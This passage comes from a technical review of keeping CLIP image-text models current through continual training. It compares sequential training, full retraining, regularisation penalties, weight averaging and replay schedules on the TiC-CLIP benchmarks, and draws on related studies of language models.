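For a margin of 0.1, this limit is 3.4 at a temperature of 0.07 and 0.0045 at 0.01, about 750 times smaller. At 0.01, training barely adjusts pairs that the model already gets right and concentrates on the few that it confuses. At 0.07, training keeps adjusting all the pairs, and the model refits to a small dataset.

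Earlier work had attributed this kind of forgetting to small batches, which contain few wrong captions to learn from. Wang and colleagues found gains at a temperature of 0.01 for every batch size from 128 to 2,048, so batch size is probably not the main cause. But their finding can't explain the drop that Mehta and colleagues saw, because those runs kept the temperature that came with each model. A developer who continues from released weights should therefore check both the temperature and the optimizer's averages before concluding that a warm start has failed.

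Both studies used fixed web datasets and had no fully retrained model to compare with, so they show how to continue training without damaging the model, but not how well continued training keeps it current.

The content of the additional data also matters. *CHIPS* (2025) continued training a CLIP model on medical images, and the model's scores on 31 general tasks fell with every method of choosing the data, though the best method made the drop smaller.

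## Training on new data alone and what it forgets

Sequential training suits a developer who can't keep old data, because each update needs only the last checkpoint and the latest year's image-text pairs. Garg and colleagues compared it with full retraining on their three datasets. Sequential training did much worse on earlier years every time, although at the larger sizes it usually learned the newest year about as well.

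### Scores on earlier years

The table shows backward transfer on the retrieval tests (average scores on earlier years) and its relative version, which subtracts each model's latest-year score.

| Dataset | Sequential | Full retraining | Gap | Relative score, sequential | Relative score, full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiC-YFCC | 42.2 | 66.1 | 23.9 | −9.5 | −6.6 |
| TiC-RedCaps | 33.0 | 48.5 | 15.5 | −3.8 | −1.0 |
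| TiC-DataComp, medium | 25.7 | 34.9 | 9.2 | −4.7 | +2.5 |
| TiC-DataComp, large | 52.6 | 64.3 | 11.7 | −8.7 | +2.2 |
| TiC-DataComp, extra-large, strict filter | 63.1 | 70.7 (cumulative) | 7.6 | −5.6 | +2.5 (cumulative) |
| TiC-DataComp, extra-large, basic filter | 51.6 | 64.6 (cumulative) | 13.0 | not reported | not reported |

The last two rows use cumulative training, because full retraining has no yearly scores at the extra-large size. At the large size, cumulative training scores 2.2 points below full retraining on earlier years, so the gaps in those rows would probably be a little wider against full retraining.

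The gap is 36% of the retrained model's score on TiC-YFCC and 18% on the large TiC-DataComp. With the basic filter, which the medium and large runs used, the gap does not shrink steadily as the dataset grows. Measured against cumulative training, it is 24% at the medium size, 15% at the large size and 20% at the extra-large size. Only the strictly filtered run has a gap as low as 11%.

The comparison is cleanest between the final models, because by the last step the sequential model has used as much compute as the fully retrained one, on the same data. In the extra-large runs, sequential training goes through each year's pairs between 3.6 and 7.8 times, and full retraining goes through all of them about 4.4 times. Most of the difference between the two final models must therefore come from the order of the data, though some may come from the learning rate, which jumps back up at the start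 of every sequential update.

### The newest year and the fixed tests

On the latest training year, sequential training does much better:

| Dataset | Latest year, sequential | Latest year, full retraining | ImageNet, sequential | ImageNet, full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiC-YFCC | 48.4 | 61.8 | 17.3 | 29.2 |
| TiC-RedCaps | 33.6 | 43.1 | 19.3 | 32.7 |
| TiC-DataComp, medium | 26.4 | 27.8 | 19.2 | 25.5 |
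| TiC-DataComp, large | 58.4 | 58.6 | 44.7 | 53.6 |
| TiC-DataComp, extra-large, strict filter | 68.9 | 68.5 (cumulative) | 66.5 | 73.3 |
| TiC-DataComp, extra-large, basic filter | 50.3 | 55.5 (cumulative) | 60.2 | 66.0 |

The near-tie at the large size depends partly on the 2019 result. The sequential model trained up to 2019 scored 61.8 on that year's test, while the retrained model scored 57.7 in what looks like an unusually weak run. In the last three steps, the sequential models were behind the retrained ones by 1.6, 1.4 and 2.3 points. Without 2019, the average gap would be 0.9 points instead of 0.2.

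Sequential training also doesn't tie with full retraining on the yearly classification test. At the large size, it got 36.9% on the latest year, while full retraining got 40.0%.

The basic-filter run at the extra-large size is a clear exception, because sequential training is 5.2 points behind cumulative training even on the newest year. Both methods also score lower in this run than at the large size, which uses about a tenth of the compute, and Garg and colleagues don't explain why. According to Apple's *Model Card for TiC-CLIP-basic-sequential*, the released sequential checkpoints were trained at this size with this filter, so other researchers can repeat the yearly tests on them.

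On ImageNet, sequential training always scores lower than full retraining, but its accuracy still rises over time. At the large size, the model from the first step classified 29.9% of the photos correctly. Six sequential updates raised this to 44.7%, while full retraining reached 53.6%. Sequential training therefore achieved about 62% of the improvement from full retraining.

ImageNet scores can rise without replay because ImageNet mostly tests common objects, which appear in every year's web data. The first model was also far from fully trained, so further training on almost any web data would help it. On tests like this, forgetting mostly means that the model improves less than it could have.

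### Falling scores and missed gains

On earlier years' retrieval, some scores do fall. The yearly results make it possible to divide the final gap into two parts. With $E$ for the scores of sequential training and $O$ for those of full retraining, as before, the final gap on the test from step $j$ is

$$O_{T,j}-E_{T,j}=\underbrace{\left(\max_i E_{i,j}-E_{T,j}\right)}_{\text{lost}}+\underbrace{\left(O_{T,j}-\max_i E_{i,j}\right)}_{\text{never gained}}$$

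The first part is how far the sequential model has dropped from its own best score on that year. The second is how far that best score was below what full retraining achieves. These are the results for the large TiC-DataComp:

| Test year | Best sequential score | Final sequential score | Final full retraining | Lost | Never gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 52.6 | 49.4 | 66.9 | 3.2 | 14.3 |
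| 2017 | 55.2 | 48.4 | 65.4 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| 2018 | 59.6 | 49.7 | 65.9 | 9.9 | 6.3 |
| 2019 | 61.8 | 52.3 | 67.2 | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| 2020 | 59.7 | 54.1 | 64.3 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 2021 | 62.4 | 58.7 | 65.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

On average, the final model is 13.8 points behind. It once had 6.5 of those points and lost them, and it never gained the other 7.3. The biggest losses are on data from 2018 and 2019, which the model had learned well before several later updates disturbed what it had learned. It trained on the 2016 data while it was still weak and never did well on it, so it had less to lose there.

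A single round of training on the 2022 data raised the score on the 2022 test by 4.6 points but lowered the score on every earlier year's test, by 2.6 points on average.

The same calculation for the other datasets gives a different picture:

| Dataset | Average final gap on earlier years | Lost | Never gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiC-YFCC | 26.1 | 2.5 | 23.6 |
| TiC-RedCaps | 17.1 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
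| TiC-DataComp, medium | 12.1 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| TiC-DataComp, large | 13.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

On TiC-RedCaps, the final sequential model has the best score of any sequential model on every earlier period, but it is still 17 points behind full retraining. At the medium size, the average loss of 1.1 points is barely larger than the test noise, and picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates any later drop. Only the large run lost much of what it had learned, probably because it had learned more.

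### Why the small datasets look worse

Sequential training has its widest gaps on the two smallest datasets, TiC-YFCC and TiC-RedCaps. Garg and colleagues examined TiC-YFCC and gave two reasons why its gap differs from that of the medium TiC-DataComp.

The Flickr photos in TiC-YFCC and the web images in TiC-DataComp change over time in different ways. After a single update on TiC-YFCC, the score on the first period's test fell from 38.7 to 33.3. After the first update on the medium-sized version of TiC-DataComp, the corresponding score rose from 13.8 to 18.3. Training on a new period's Flickr photos apparently refreshes what the model learned from the previous period less well than training on new web images does, perhaps because many Flickr photos show particular trips and events.

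The other is the amount of training per pair. TiC-YFCC has about half as many pairs as the filtered medium TiC-DataComp, but its runs used slightly more compute. Over the whole sequence, they processed about 164 million pairs, or 11 passes over the data, compared with about 5 passes for the medium TiC-DataComp.

To test this, the researchers reran TiC-YFCC with $1.5\times10^{18}$ multiply-accumulate operations instead of $3.4\times10^{18}$, which brings it down to about 5 passes as well:

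| | Sequential, original compute | Cumulative, original compute | Sequential, less compute | Cumulative, less compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest period | 48.4 | 60.2 | 42.0 | 38.7 |
| Earlier periods | 42.2 | 66.4 | 27.0 | 46.3 |
| Later periods | 23.7 | 27.6 | 15.7 | 17.3 |

With less compute, sequential training goes from trailing cumulative training on the latest period to leading it by 3.3 points, probably because repeating the same few million pairs brings diminishing gains. The additional compute in the original runs added 21.5 points to cumulative training on the latest period, but only 6.4 to sequential training.

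In the rerun, the gap on earlier periods shrank from 24.2 points to 19.3, but cumulative training's score fell by a larger proportion, so the gap grew from 36% to 42% of that score. Compute per pair explains why sequential training learned the newest Flickr photos poorly, but not why it did so badly on the old ones.

### Model size, amount of training and learning rate

All the CLIP runs in *TiC-CLIP* used the same ViT-B/16 image encoder, so the larger-scale runs had more data and more training but not a larger model. Evidence on how model size affects forgetting comes mostly from language models.

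Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, argue that a model forgets when it has little spare capacity. They trained a model with 6 million weights on mixtures of English and Spanish, then continued training it on Spanish. After 20 tokens of initial training per weight, the model could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but after 17,000 tokens per weight, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Among models that started with equal loss, larger ones forgot less.

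This fits the CLIP results. Between the medium and large TiC-DataComp, compute rises ninefold while the model stays the same size, and the average drop in performance on earlier years rises from 1.1 to 6.5 points. But a weaker model also has less performance to lose, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart without training a larger CLIP model on the same yearly data.

Other studies disagree about how much model size reduces forgetting. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), fine-tuning erased up to 80% of the smallest language models' progress from their original training, and larger models kept more. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low to moderate forgetting when developers continue training a language model on a new domain, and only a marginal benefit from size. *The Importance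 of Being Lazy* (2025) describes earlier studies in which size helped only pretrained models, or in which longer training removed the benefit. A larger CLIP model may therefore not prevent forgetting.

Early training can also make later data harder to learn, as in loss of plasticity. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained language models of three sizes, from 100 million to 1 billion weights. Some models trained on English text for the first half of training and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, then all of them trained mostly on English for the second half. At all three sizes, the models that started on other data ended with clearly higher loss on English. A similar effect might explain part of the sequential CLIP models' small deficit on the newest year, though it is probably weaker there because web images from 2021 and 2022 are much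 more alike than Finnish and English.

The learning rate also affects forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that a low rate in the later training reduced forgetting, but the model needed proportionally more steps to learn the new data. Mixing in old data allowed a high rate without much forgetting. Garg and colleagues chose their constant maximum rate by testing cumulative training, which has old pairs in its batches, so the best rate for sequential training could well be lower. For language models, Li and colleagues found that lowering the maximum rate from month to month reduced forgetting without replay, but did not prevent it.

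### Penalising changed predictions

Several methods aim to protect a model from forgetting without storing its old training data. One is Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which penalises the updated model when its predictions differ from the old model's. *Don't Stop Learning* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adapted LwF to CLIP, and Garg and colleagues based their version on that work.

At each training step, a frozen copy of the last checkpoint also processes the new batch. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the current model assigns to caption $j$ for image $i$, and $p^{\text{old}}_{ij}$ the probability from the frozen copy. In its standard form, the loss is

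$$L_{\text{LwF}}=L+\beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p^{\text{old}}_{ij}\log\frac{p^{\text{old}}_{ij}}{p_{ij}}$$

where $L$ is the usual CLIP loss and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the two models agree.

This method penalizes the model for correcting the old model's mistakes, as the batch of three from the first section shows. The old model gives the nurse photo a probability of 0.245 for its own caption and 0.665 for the bicycle caption. If training raises the similarity between the photo and its own caption from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of the correct caption rises to 0.705. The CLIP loss for that photo falls by 1.06, but the penalty rises from 0 to 0.45, which cancels over 40% of the improvement when $\beta=1$. If surgical masks are new this year, the old model's errors about them become part of the training target.

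The penalty also uses only new pictures and captions. It keeps the model's outputs on this year's data close to the old model's, which doesn't necessarily preserve performance on 2016 data. Marek and colleagues applied a similar penalty to old text, either stored or generated by the old model, and it nearly eliminated forgetting in a model with 205 million weights. A CLIP model can't generate old images or captions, so the same approach would require storing old data.

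Ding and colleagues suggest a partial way around this. Their variant feeds randomly made-up word sequences to the old and new text encoders and penalises changes in how images match them. It did better than plain LwF when they fine-tuned a CLIP model on 80 object classes, which is a much narrower task than a year of web data. Garg and colleagues tested only the plain version:

| Dataset | Method | ImageNet | Latest period | Earlier periods |
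|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiC-YFCC | Sequential | 17.3 | 48.4 | 42.2 |
| TiC-YFCC | LwF | 16.9 | 56.0 | 36.6 |
| TiC-RedCaps | Sequential | 19.3 | 33.6 | 33.0 |
| TiC-RedCaps | LwF | 21.6 | 36.0 | 35.4 |
| TiC-DataComp, medium | Sequential | 19.2 | 26.4 | 25.7 |
| TiC-DataComp, medium | LwF | 19.2 | 26.6 | 25.6 |

LwF helped a little on TiC-RedCaps and made no difference on the medium-sized version of TiC-DataComp. Although LwF is meant to reduce forgetting, on TiC-YFCC it improved performance on the latest period by 7.6 points and worsened it on earlier periods by 5.6 points.

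The text of *TiC-CLIP* contradicts these results. It reports that LwF gives a 7% improvement on earlier years on the medium TiC-DataComp, but the scores are 25.6 for LwF and 25.7 for sequential training. The October 2023 version has the same claim and the same scores. Garg and colleagues may have meant the gain on TiC-YFCC's latest period, which is about that size. The table is more reliable than the text, and it shows no benefit for earlier years.

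LwF's frozen copy of the model adds 20–27% to the compute. On the medium TiC-DataComp, cumulative training with about the same extra compute scored 36.7 on earlier years, 11 points higher than LwF.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) protects the weights themselves, and the more a weight matters for the old data, the more strongly it resists change. Let $\theta_i$ be a weight and $\theta_{t-1,i}$ its value after the previous update. The loss is

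$$L_{\text{EWC}}=L+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_{t-1,i}\right)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. $F_i$, the weight's Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. A common estimate is the average squared gradient of the log-probability on the old data. With $\lambda=10$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if $F_i=10$, but only 0.005 if $F_i=0.1$. The optimizer is therefore free to change weights that the old data hardly used.

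A developer can calculate $F$ just before deleting a year's data and keep one number per weight. Someone who starts from another organisation's model can't easily do this. Ding and colleagues left EWC out of their experiments because it needs information from the original training.

Garg and colleagues tested four strengths on the medium TiC-DataComp, at 20% more compute than sequential training:

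| Method | ImageNet | Latest year | Earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 19.2 | 26.4 | 25.7 |
| EWC, $\lambda=1$ | 18.7 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| EWC, $\lambda=10$ | 18.1 | 25.7 | 24.8 |
| EWC, $\lambda=100$ | 17.6 | 25.4 | 24.4 |
| EWC, $\lambda=400$ | 17.0 | 24.9 | 24.1 |

EWC did worse than sequential training without a penalty, and stronger penalties made the results worse, even on the earlier years they should have protected. This makes sense because, at this size, the sequential model's gap came from losing only about 1 point on earlier years and failing to gain 11. There was little to protect, and holding the weights in place also limited improvement.

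The test is therefore unfavourable to both penalties. They might do better on the large TiC-DataComp, where the model lost 6.5 points, but *TiC-CLIP* has no results for them there. Li and colleagues did try LwF and EWC on language models with 3 billion weights, where forgetting was severe, but neither was enough to prevent it. Both also took more memory and time than replay.

Restricting which weights can change doesn't reliably prevent forgetting either. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

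### Averaging old and new weights

Patching lets the model train freely on the new data and then averages the result with the old model. At each step, training starts from the previous averaged weights $\bar\theta_{t-1}$ and produces $\theta_t$. The new averaged model is

$$\bar\theta_t=\alpha\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t=\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\left(\theta_t-\bar\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

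with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The second form shows that patching keeps only part of each update. With $\alpha=0.3$, for example, the weights move 70% of the way from the old model to the new one.

Patching takes no additional training compute, and it was the only one of the three methods to improve earlier years on every dataset where Garg and colleagues tried it:

| Dataset | Earlier years | Latest year | ImageNet |
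|---|---|---|---|
| TiC-YFCC | 44.7 (+2.5) | 53.4 (+5.0) | 18.9 (+1.6) |
| TiC-RedCaps | 34.8 (+1.8) | 34.8 (+1.2) | 21.3 (+2.0) |
| TiC-DataComp, medium | 26.9 (+1.2) | 25.4 (−1.0) | 19.3 (+0.1) |
| TiC-DataComp, large | 55.2 (+2.6) | 57.5 (−0.9) | 45.8 (+1.1) |

The numbers in brackets are the differences from sequential training. Garg and colleagues describe the gain on the large TiC-DataComp as 5%, which is relative to a score of 52.6; the absolute gain is 2.6 points. On earlier years, this closes a little over a fifth of the gap to full retraining. On both sizes of TiC-DataComp, the method lowers the score on the newest year by about a point, as expected, because it undoes part of each update.

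Patching still uses some old data, because Garg and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by testing different mixtures on retrieval from earlier periods. A few thousand old pairs per period are enough for this test, but a developer whose deletion rules also cover test data would have to choose $\alpha$ without them.

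## Choosing which old and new data to train on

Penalties and weight averaging recover little of the performance lost by training only on new data. Replaying all the old data recovers most of it but takes storage and training time, so a developer has to decide how much old data to keep, how to spread it over the years, and which new image-text pairs to use.

### Two rules for keeping less old data

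Garg and colleagues tested two rules that limit replay. Let $D$ be the number of pairs in the new batch. Both rules keep only $D$ old pairs, chosen at random, so the model never trains on more than $2D$ pairs in one step. The rules divide the old pairs differently between the years:

- The halving rule (Cumulative-Exp) cuts what remains of each older year in half at every step and fills the other half of the buffer with last year's data. In the third step, the buffer holds $D/2$ pairs from year 1 and $D/2$ from year 2. In the fourth step, these shrink to $D/4$ each, and $D/2$ pairs from year 3 join them.
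- The equal-shares rule (Cumulative-Equal) gives every past year the same space. In the third step, that is $D/2$ each for years 1 and 2, and in the fourth step $D/3$ each for years 1, 2 and 3.

If each year adds 12 million pairs, the model trains on 24 million pairs in the fourth step under either rule, instead of 48 million with full replay. The halving rule takes 3, 3 and 6 million old pairs from the first, second and third years, and the equal-shares rule takes 4 million from each. By the seventh step, the total is $2D$ instead of $7D$, a 3.5-fold reduction. For the actual TiC-DataComp batches, the reduction is about fourfold because 2022 had fewer pairs than most other years.

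The rules also change how much of the training goes to each year. These are the shares in the last step of TiC-DataComp, calculated from the yearly counts after basic filtering:

| Data from | Everything replayed | Halving | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| 2017 | 13.6% | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| 2018 | 17.0% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| 2019 | 17.7% | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| 2020 | 14.2% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
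| 2021 | 16.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| 2022 (new) | 12.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Under both limited rules, half of the training goes to the newest year, about four times as much as with full replay.

### What a smaller buffer costs

At the large size, the smaller buffers lose little:

| Replay | ImageNet | Latest year | Earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sequential) | 44.7 | 58.4 | 52.6 |
| Halving | 47.3 | 58.4 | 60.4 |
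| Equal shares | 47.7 | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| Everything | 48.9 | 57.3 | 62.1 |

Full replay scores 9.5 points higher than sequential training on retrieval for earlier years. The halving rule achieves 82% of that gain and the equal-shares rule 87%. On ImageNet, they achieve 62% and 71% of full replay's gain. Both rules score about a point higher than full replay on the latest year, probably because they train on a larger share of new data.

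Garg and colleagues say the limited rules stay within 2% of full replay, but this holds only on TiC-DataComp. On TiC-YFCC, the two rules score 24.1 and 23.9 on ImageNet, compared with 29.3 for full replay, and both lose 6 points on earlier periods. On TiC-RedCaps, they lose 4 to 5 points on both measures. Both datasets have only four steps, so the limited rules discard a smaller fraction of the data than on TiC-DataComp.

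The likely reason is that the model repeats the smaller dataset more often. In the last step on TiC-YFCC, it goes through the reduced data about 9 times, compared with 2.5 times on the large TiC-DataComp, and it probably learns less from later passes over the same pairs. On the larger dataset, the compute for the last step covers only about 60% of the old pairs, so full replay couldn't use all of them anyway. A developer with plenty of data and little compute can therefore discard more data than a developer with a small dataset. The extra-large runs did not include either rule, so nobody has checked whether the loss keeps shrinking.

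At the large size, equal shares and halving differ by half a point or less, which is within the noise of the tests, and halving is slightly ahead on ImageNet for TiC-YFCC, although Garg and colleagues describe equal shares as consistently better. The choice should matter more over a longer sequence. In the 20th step, halving would keep $D/2^{18}$ pairs from the first year. If $D$ were the size of 2022's batch at the extra-large scale, that would be about 1,400 pairs, compared with nearly 20 million under equal shares.

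### Choosing old pairs by score or by count

Garg and colleagues tested whether some old pairs are more useful to train on than a random selection. On TiC-YFCC, they used the latest model to score how well each old image matched its caption. One version kept the half with the lowest scores, on the theory that these pairs were harder and needed more training. Another kept the half with the highest scores, on the theory that these were cleaner. Both came within 0.2 points of random selection on ImageNet and within 0.5 points on yearly retrieval, and the scoring took an additional pass through all the data.

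TiC-YFCC may be a poor dataset for detecting a benefit, because OpenAI had already selected its photos for natural captions. The match between image and caption might matter more in raw web data, which contain many more mismatched pairs.

The other attempt, on the medium TiC-DataComp, changed the equal-shares rule in two ways at once. It chose the old pairs that training had used least so far, and it repeated old pairs until every year had equal weight. Scores fell from 31.8 to 28.9 on earlier years and from 26.8 to 23.7 on the latest year, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 22.1 to 18.1. Garg and colleagues call this a slight loss, but it leaves ImageNet accuracy below the 19.2 that sequential training reached without replay.

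They suggest that additional examples from one year add less and less, an idea they take from Cui and colleagues (2019). In this view, the first example counts fully, and each later one counts slightly less because it overlaps with those before it. The "effective" number of examples in a set of $n$ is

$$E_n=1+\beta+\beta^2+\dots+\beta^{n-1}=\frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the value of new examples declines. However large $n$ is, the sum stays below $1/(1-\beta)$. With $\beta=0.9999$, the limit is 10,000. The smallest old sample in the last step had about 400,000 pairs and the new batch had 3.7 million, yet both count as almost exactly 10,000. On this measure the old years already have enough weight, and repeating their pairs can't help.

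The argument depends heavily on $\beta$. At 0.999999, the old sample counts as 330,000 examples and the new batch as 976,000, so the old years would be underweighted after all. Cui and colleagues developed the formula for classes of labelled examples, and a year of web images is far more varied than a single class, so a very high $\beta$ is plausible. Full replay also reached 24.0 on ImageNet with the same compute, so more distinct old pairs did help.

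A simpler explanation is that the model saw the same few old pairs too often. The low share of new data can't account for the loss by itself, because giving every year equal weight leaves the newest year a seventh of the training, about the same as under full replay, which scored 26.4 on the latest year. With equal weights, however, the model would go through the smallest old sample about seven times in the last step, and through the new batch less than once. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also found a benefit from variety. Of two ways of replaying the same proportion of old text, the one covering a wider range of facts led to noticeably less forgetting.

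### How much to replay over many updates

Seven yearly steps are too few to show how a replay rule behaves in the long run. The 114 monthly crawls that Li and colleagues used for their language models show this better. One of their replay rules gave every month seen so far an equal share, so the newest month made up $1/t$ of the training text in month $t$, which is roughly the same as replaying everything. Another rule always gave half of the training text to the newest month and divided the rest equally among the earlier ones, like the equal-shares rule for CLIP.

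They measured how much worse each model predicted held-out text than a model retrained on all the months, using the logarithm of perplexity. A score of 0.08 means about 8% higher perplexity, and lower is better. In their runs with the smaller budget, they tried a range of shares:

| Share of training on the newest month | Earlier months | Latest month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no replay) | 0.072 | 0.027 |
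| 90% | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| 70% | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| 30% | 0.022 | 0.052 |
| 10% | 0.022 | 0.066 |
| $1/t$ | 0.023 | 0.074 |

Spending a tenth of the training on old text removes almost half of the loss on earlier months and barely worsens results on the newest month. Raising that share above half hardly helps the earlier months and steadily worsens results on the newest.

With twice the budget, the gap on earlier months was 0.082 without replay, 0.007 with half replay and 0.001 with the $1/t$ rule. On the latest month, though, the gap was 0.007 with half replay and 0.044 with the $1/t$ rule. Under the $1/t$ rule, new data makes up about 26 million of the last month's 2.9 billion tokens, or less than 1%.

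Li and colleagues note that this differs from the CLIP result, where replaying everything worked best, and attribute the difference to the number of steps. The same problem may already be present in the CLIP results. In the large-scale table, full replay is the only method that scores clearly below sequential training on the latest year, and the newest data made up 13% of its training mix. After 20 equal yearly steps that share would be 5%, and with monthly updates it would fall below 5% in under two years. Fixing the share of new data at about half avoids this, and Li and colleagues recommend half or slightly more as a reasonable default.

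Another rule favoured recent months, giving half of the training to the newest month and a quarter to the ten months before it, then halving the share for each older group of ten. On the general web text, giving the newest month 70% worked better than this rule, both on earlier months (0.028 against 0.037) and on the latest (0.035 against 0.038). For long sequences, this is a better reason to prefer equal shares to halving than the tiny differences in the CLIP runs.

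### Where replay mattered less

The best amount of replay also varied by subject. These are Li and colleagues' scores on earlier periods for the runs with the larger budget:

| Test | No replay | Half replayed | $1/t$ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.048 | 0.000 | −0.025 |
| Documentation of NumPy | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Unchanged Wikipedia passages | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
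| Changed Wikipedia passages | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Programming questions on Stack Overflow | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| Documentation of PyTorch | −0.020 | 0.020 | 0.106 |

Replaying older crawls improved scores on mathematics and on NumPy, a programming library from 1995, because those crawls contain much of the useful text. It lowered scores on Stack Overflow and on PyTorch, a library released in 2016. For PyTorch, replay fills part of the training data with pages from before the library existed. The drops are surprising because these are scores on earlier periods, which replay should protect.

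Replay made little difference for Wikipedia. The test counts only proper nouns, and later crawls apparently repeat the same facts often enough for the model to retain them, even though it forgets other features of the old pages, such as their formatting.

No one has run the same comparison by subject on CLIP models. If the pattern carries over, a model for identifying plants would benefit from a large share of old pictures, while a model for a shop selling new phones might do better with less. General-purpose models serve both kinds of users, which is another reason to use a moderate share. Li and colleagues suggest that future work could adjust the share during training. Two later papers on language models look for better ways to decide when to bring back old text. *When to Review* (2026) borrows the idea of spaced repetition, and *Replay on Demand* (2026) aims for a schedule that emerges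 during training.

Repeated pages in new data also act as unplanned replay, so removing them has side effects. By default, Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates only within each month. When they removed them across blocks of up to ten months, the half-replay model improved slightly on Wikipedia but got much worse on earlier NumPy documentation, from 0.029 to 0.085. They suspect this happened because rare subjects had few pages to begin with. Nobody has measured how removing exact repeats from the CLIP data affected rare subjects.

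### Filters that favour old data

Many captions in web data have little to do with their images, so developers filter each new batch before training. The basic filter in *TiC-CLIP*, which uses no CLIP model, kept 20% to 29% of each year's pairs, with no trend over time. Stricter filters usually rely on an existing CLIP model. According to *Filter Like You Test* (2025), which surveys these methods, the makers of LAION-5B ranked pairs mainly by a pretrained CLIP model's score for the similarity between image and caption. "Bestpool", the best filter in the original DataComp experiments, combines such a score with similarity to ImageNet's training photos.

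In the batch of three from the first section, the old model gives the dog and bicycle photos a similarity of 0.3 to their captions, but gives the photo of the nurse in a surgical mask only 0.1. A filter that requires at least 0.2 would drop the nurse pair, even though its caption is correct and the new model would have learned something from it. The old model can give low scores to both unfamiliar subjects and bad captions, so the filter can't separate them.

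Suppose a new subject makes up 1% of the year's pairs, and an old model used as a filter keeps 30% of familiar pairs but only 10% of those on the new subject. The subject's share then falls to 0.34%, about a third of what it was. Any model trained on the selected pairs gets recent data with much of the new material removed, so its training is skewed toward subjects that were already familiar when the old model was trained.

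The age of the CLIP model behind Bestpool may not be the only reason the filter kept a larger share of the old pairs than of the new ones. Old images still online in 2022 may come from better-kept sites with more accurate captions. The comparison with ImageNet, whose photos are even older, may also disadvantage recent images.

It is also unclear how much Bestpool's bias towards old data hurts performance. Garg and colleagues report that Bestpool raised fully retrained models' scores by about 6 points on static tasks and lowered them by over 5 on yearly retrieval, but their cumulatively trained models did better with Bestpool on both. On retrieval, the lead was 6.1 points on earlier years, 13.0 on the latest year and 9.5 on later years. A filter biased towards old data should have its largest lead on earlier years, but the lead was smallest there.

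The unexplained low scores of the cumulative run with the basic filter may be the cause, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. The evidence for the uneven selection is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 5-point loss. Even a substantial bias doesn't stop a model from learning about recent years, since OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-5B were among those whose scores held up on the 2021–2022 test pairs.

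A filter can also be too new for the data it selects. In a yearly simulation, an OpenAI model trained on data up to 2020 shouldn't be available to choose pairs for 2016, so the early Bestpool steps benefit from knowledge that a real developer would have lacked. For the same reason, Li and colleagues left out a quality classifier that had been trained on data from all months, including text written by GPT-4.

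### Keeping new subjects in the mix

One remedy is to use the filter to give some pairs more weight without removing the others. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, tested this on 11.5 million DataComp pairs. They cite the bias of OpenAI's model towards older events as a reason to avoid it as the only judge. All the models below trained for the same number of steps:

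| Training data | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9.0 | 14.1 | 19.0 |
| Only the 30% that OpenAI's CLIP scored highest | 7.3 | 10.2 | 17.3 |
| All pairs plus that 30% again | 9.8 | 14.4 | 19.6 |
| All pairs plus the model's own top 30%, updated eight times | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.2 |

The differences in the last column are within the variation between runs, but most of those on ImageNet are larger. Training on the filtered selection alone gave the worst results because the model went through it about 30 times. In a run one eighth as long, the average was 15.8 with the same selection and 13.5 with the full data. A strict filter is thus most useful when training is short relative to the amount of data, as it is in the extra-large *TiC-CLIP* runs.

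In the invented example, the new subject would make up 0.85% of the training pairs after mixing, compared with 0.34% after strict filtering. The method in the last row of the table also suits yearly updates because the filter is the model being trained, so it learns from newer data in each round. Nicolicioiu and colleagues went through 128 million pairs once, in ten parts, and used the current model to choose which pairs in the next part to repeat. This did better than using all the pairs equally or using only the selected ones.

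A developer could do the same with each new year's data, although last year's model would still score this year's subjects too low at first. The experiments did not use dated data or yearly tests, so it is plausible but unproven that the method helps keep a model current. The compute comparison also excludes the compute used to score the pairs.

Another option is to rank pairs within each year and keep the same percentage from every year. This removes the imbalance between years without extra computation, but new subjects within a year would still rank low. Developers can check for that by comparing the share of captions that mention recent subjects before and after filtering. If "covid" appears in a much smaller share afterwards, the filter is removing subjects the update was supposed to add.

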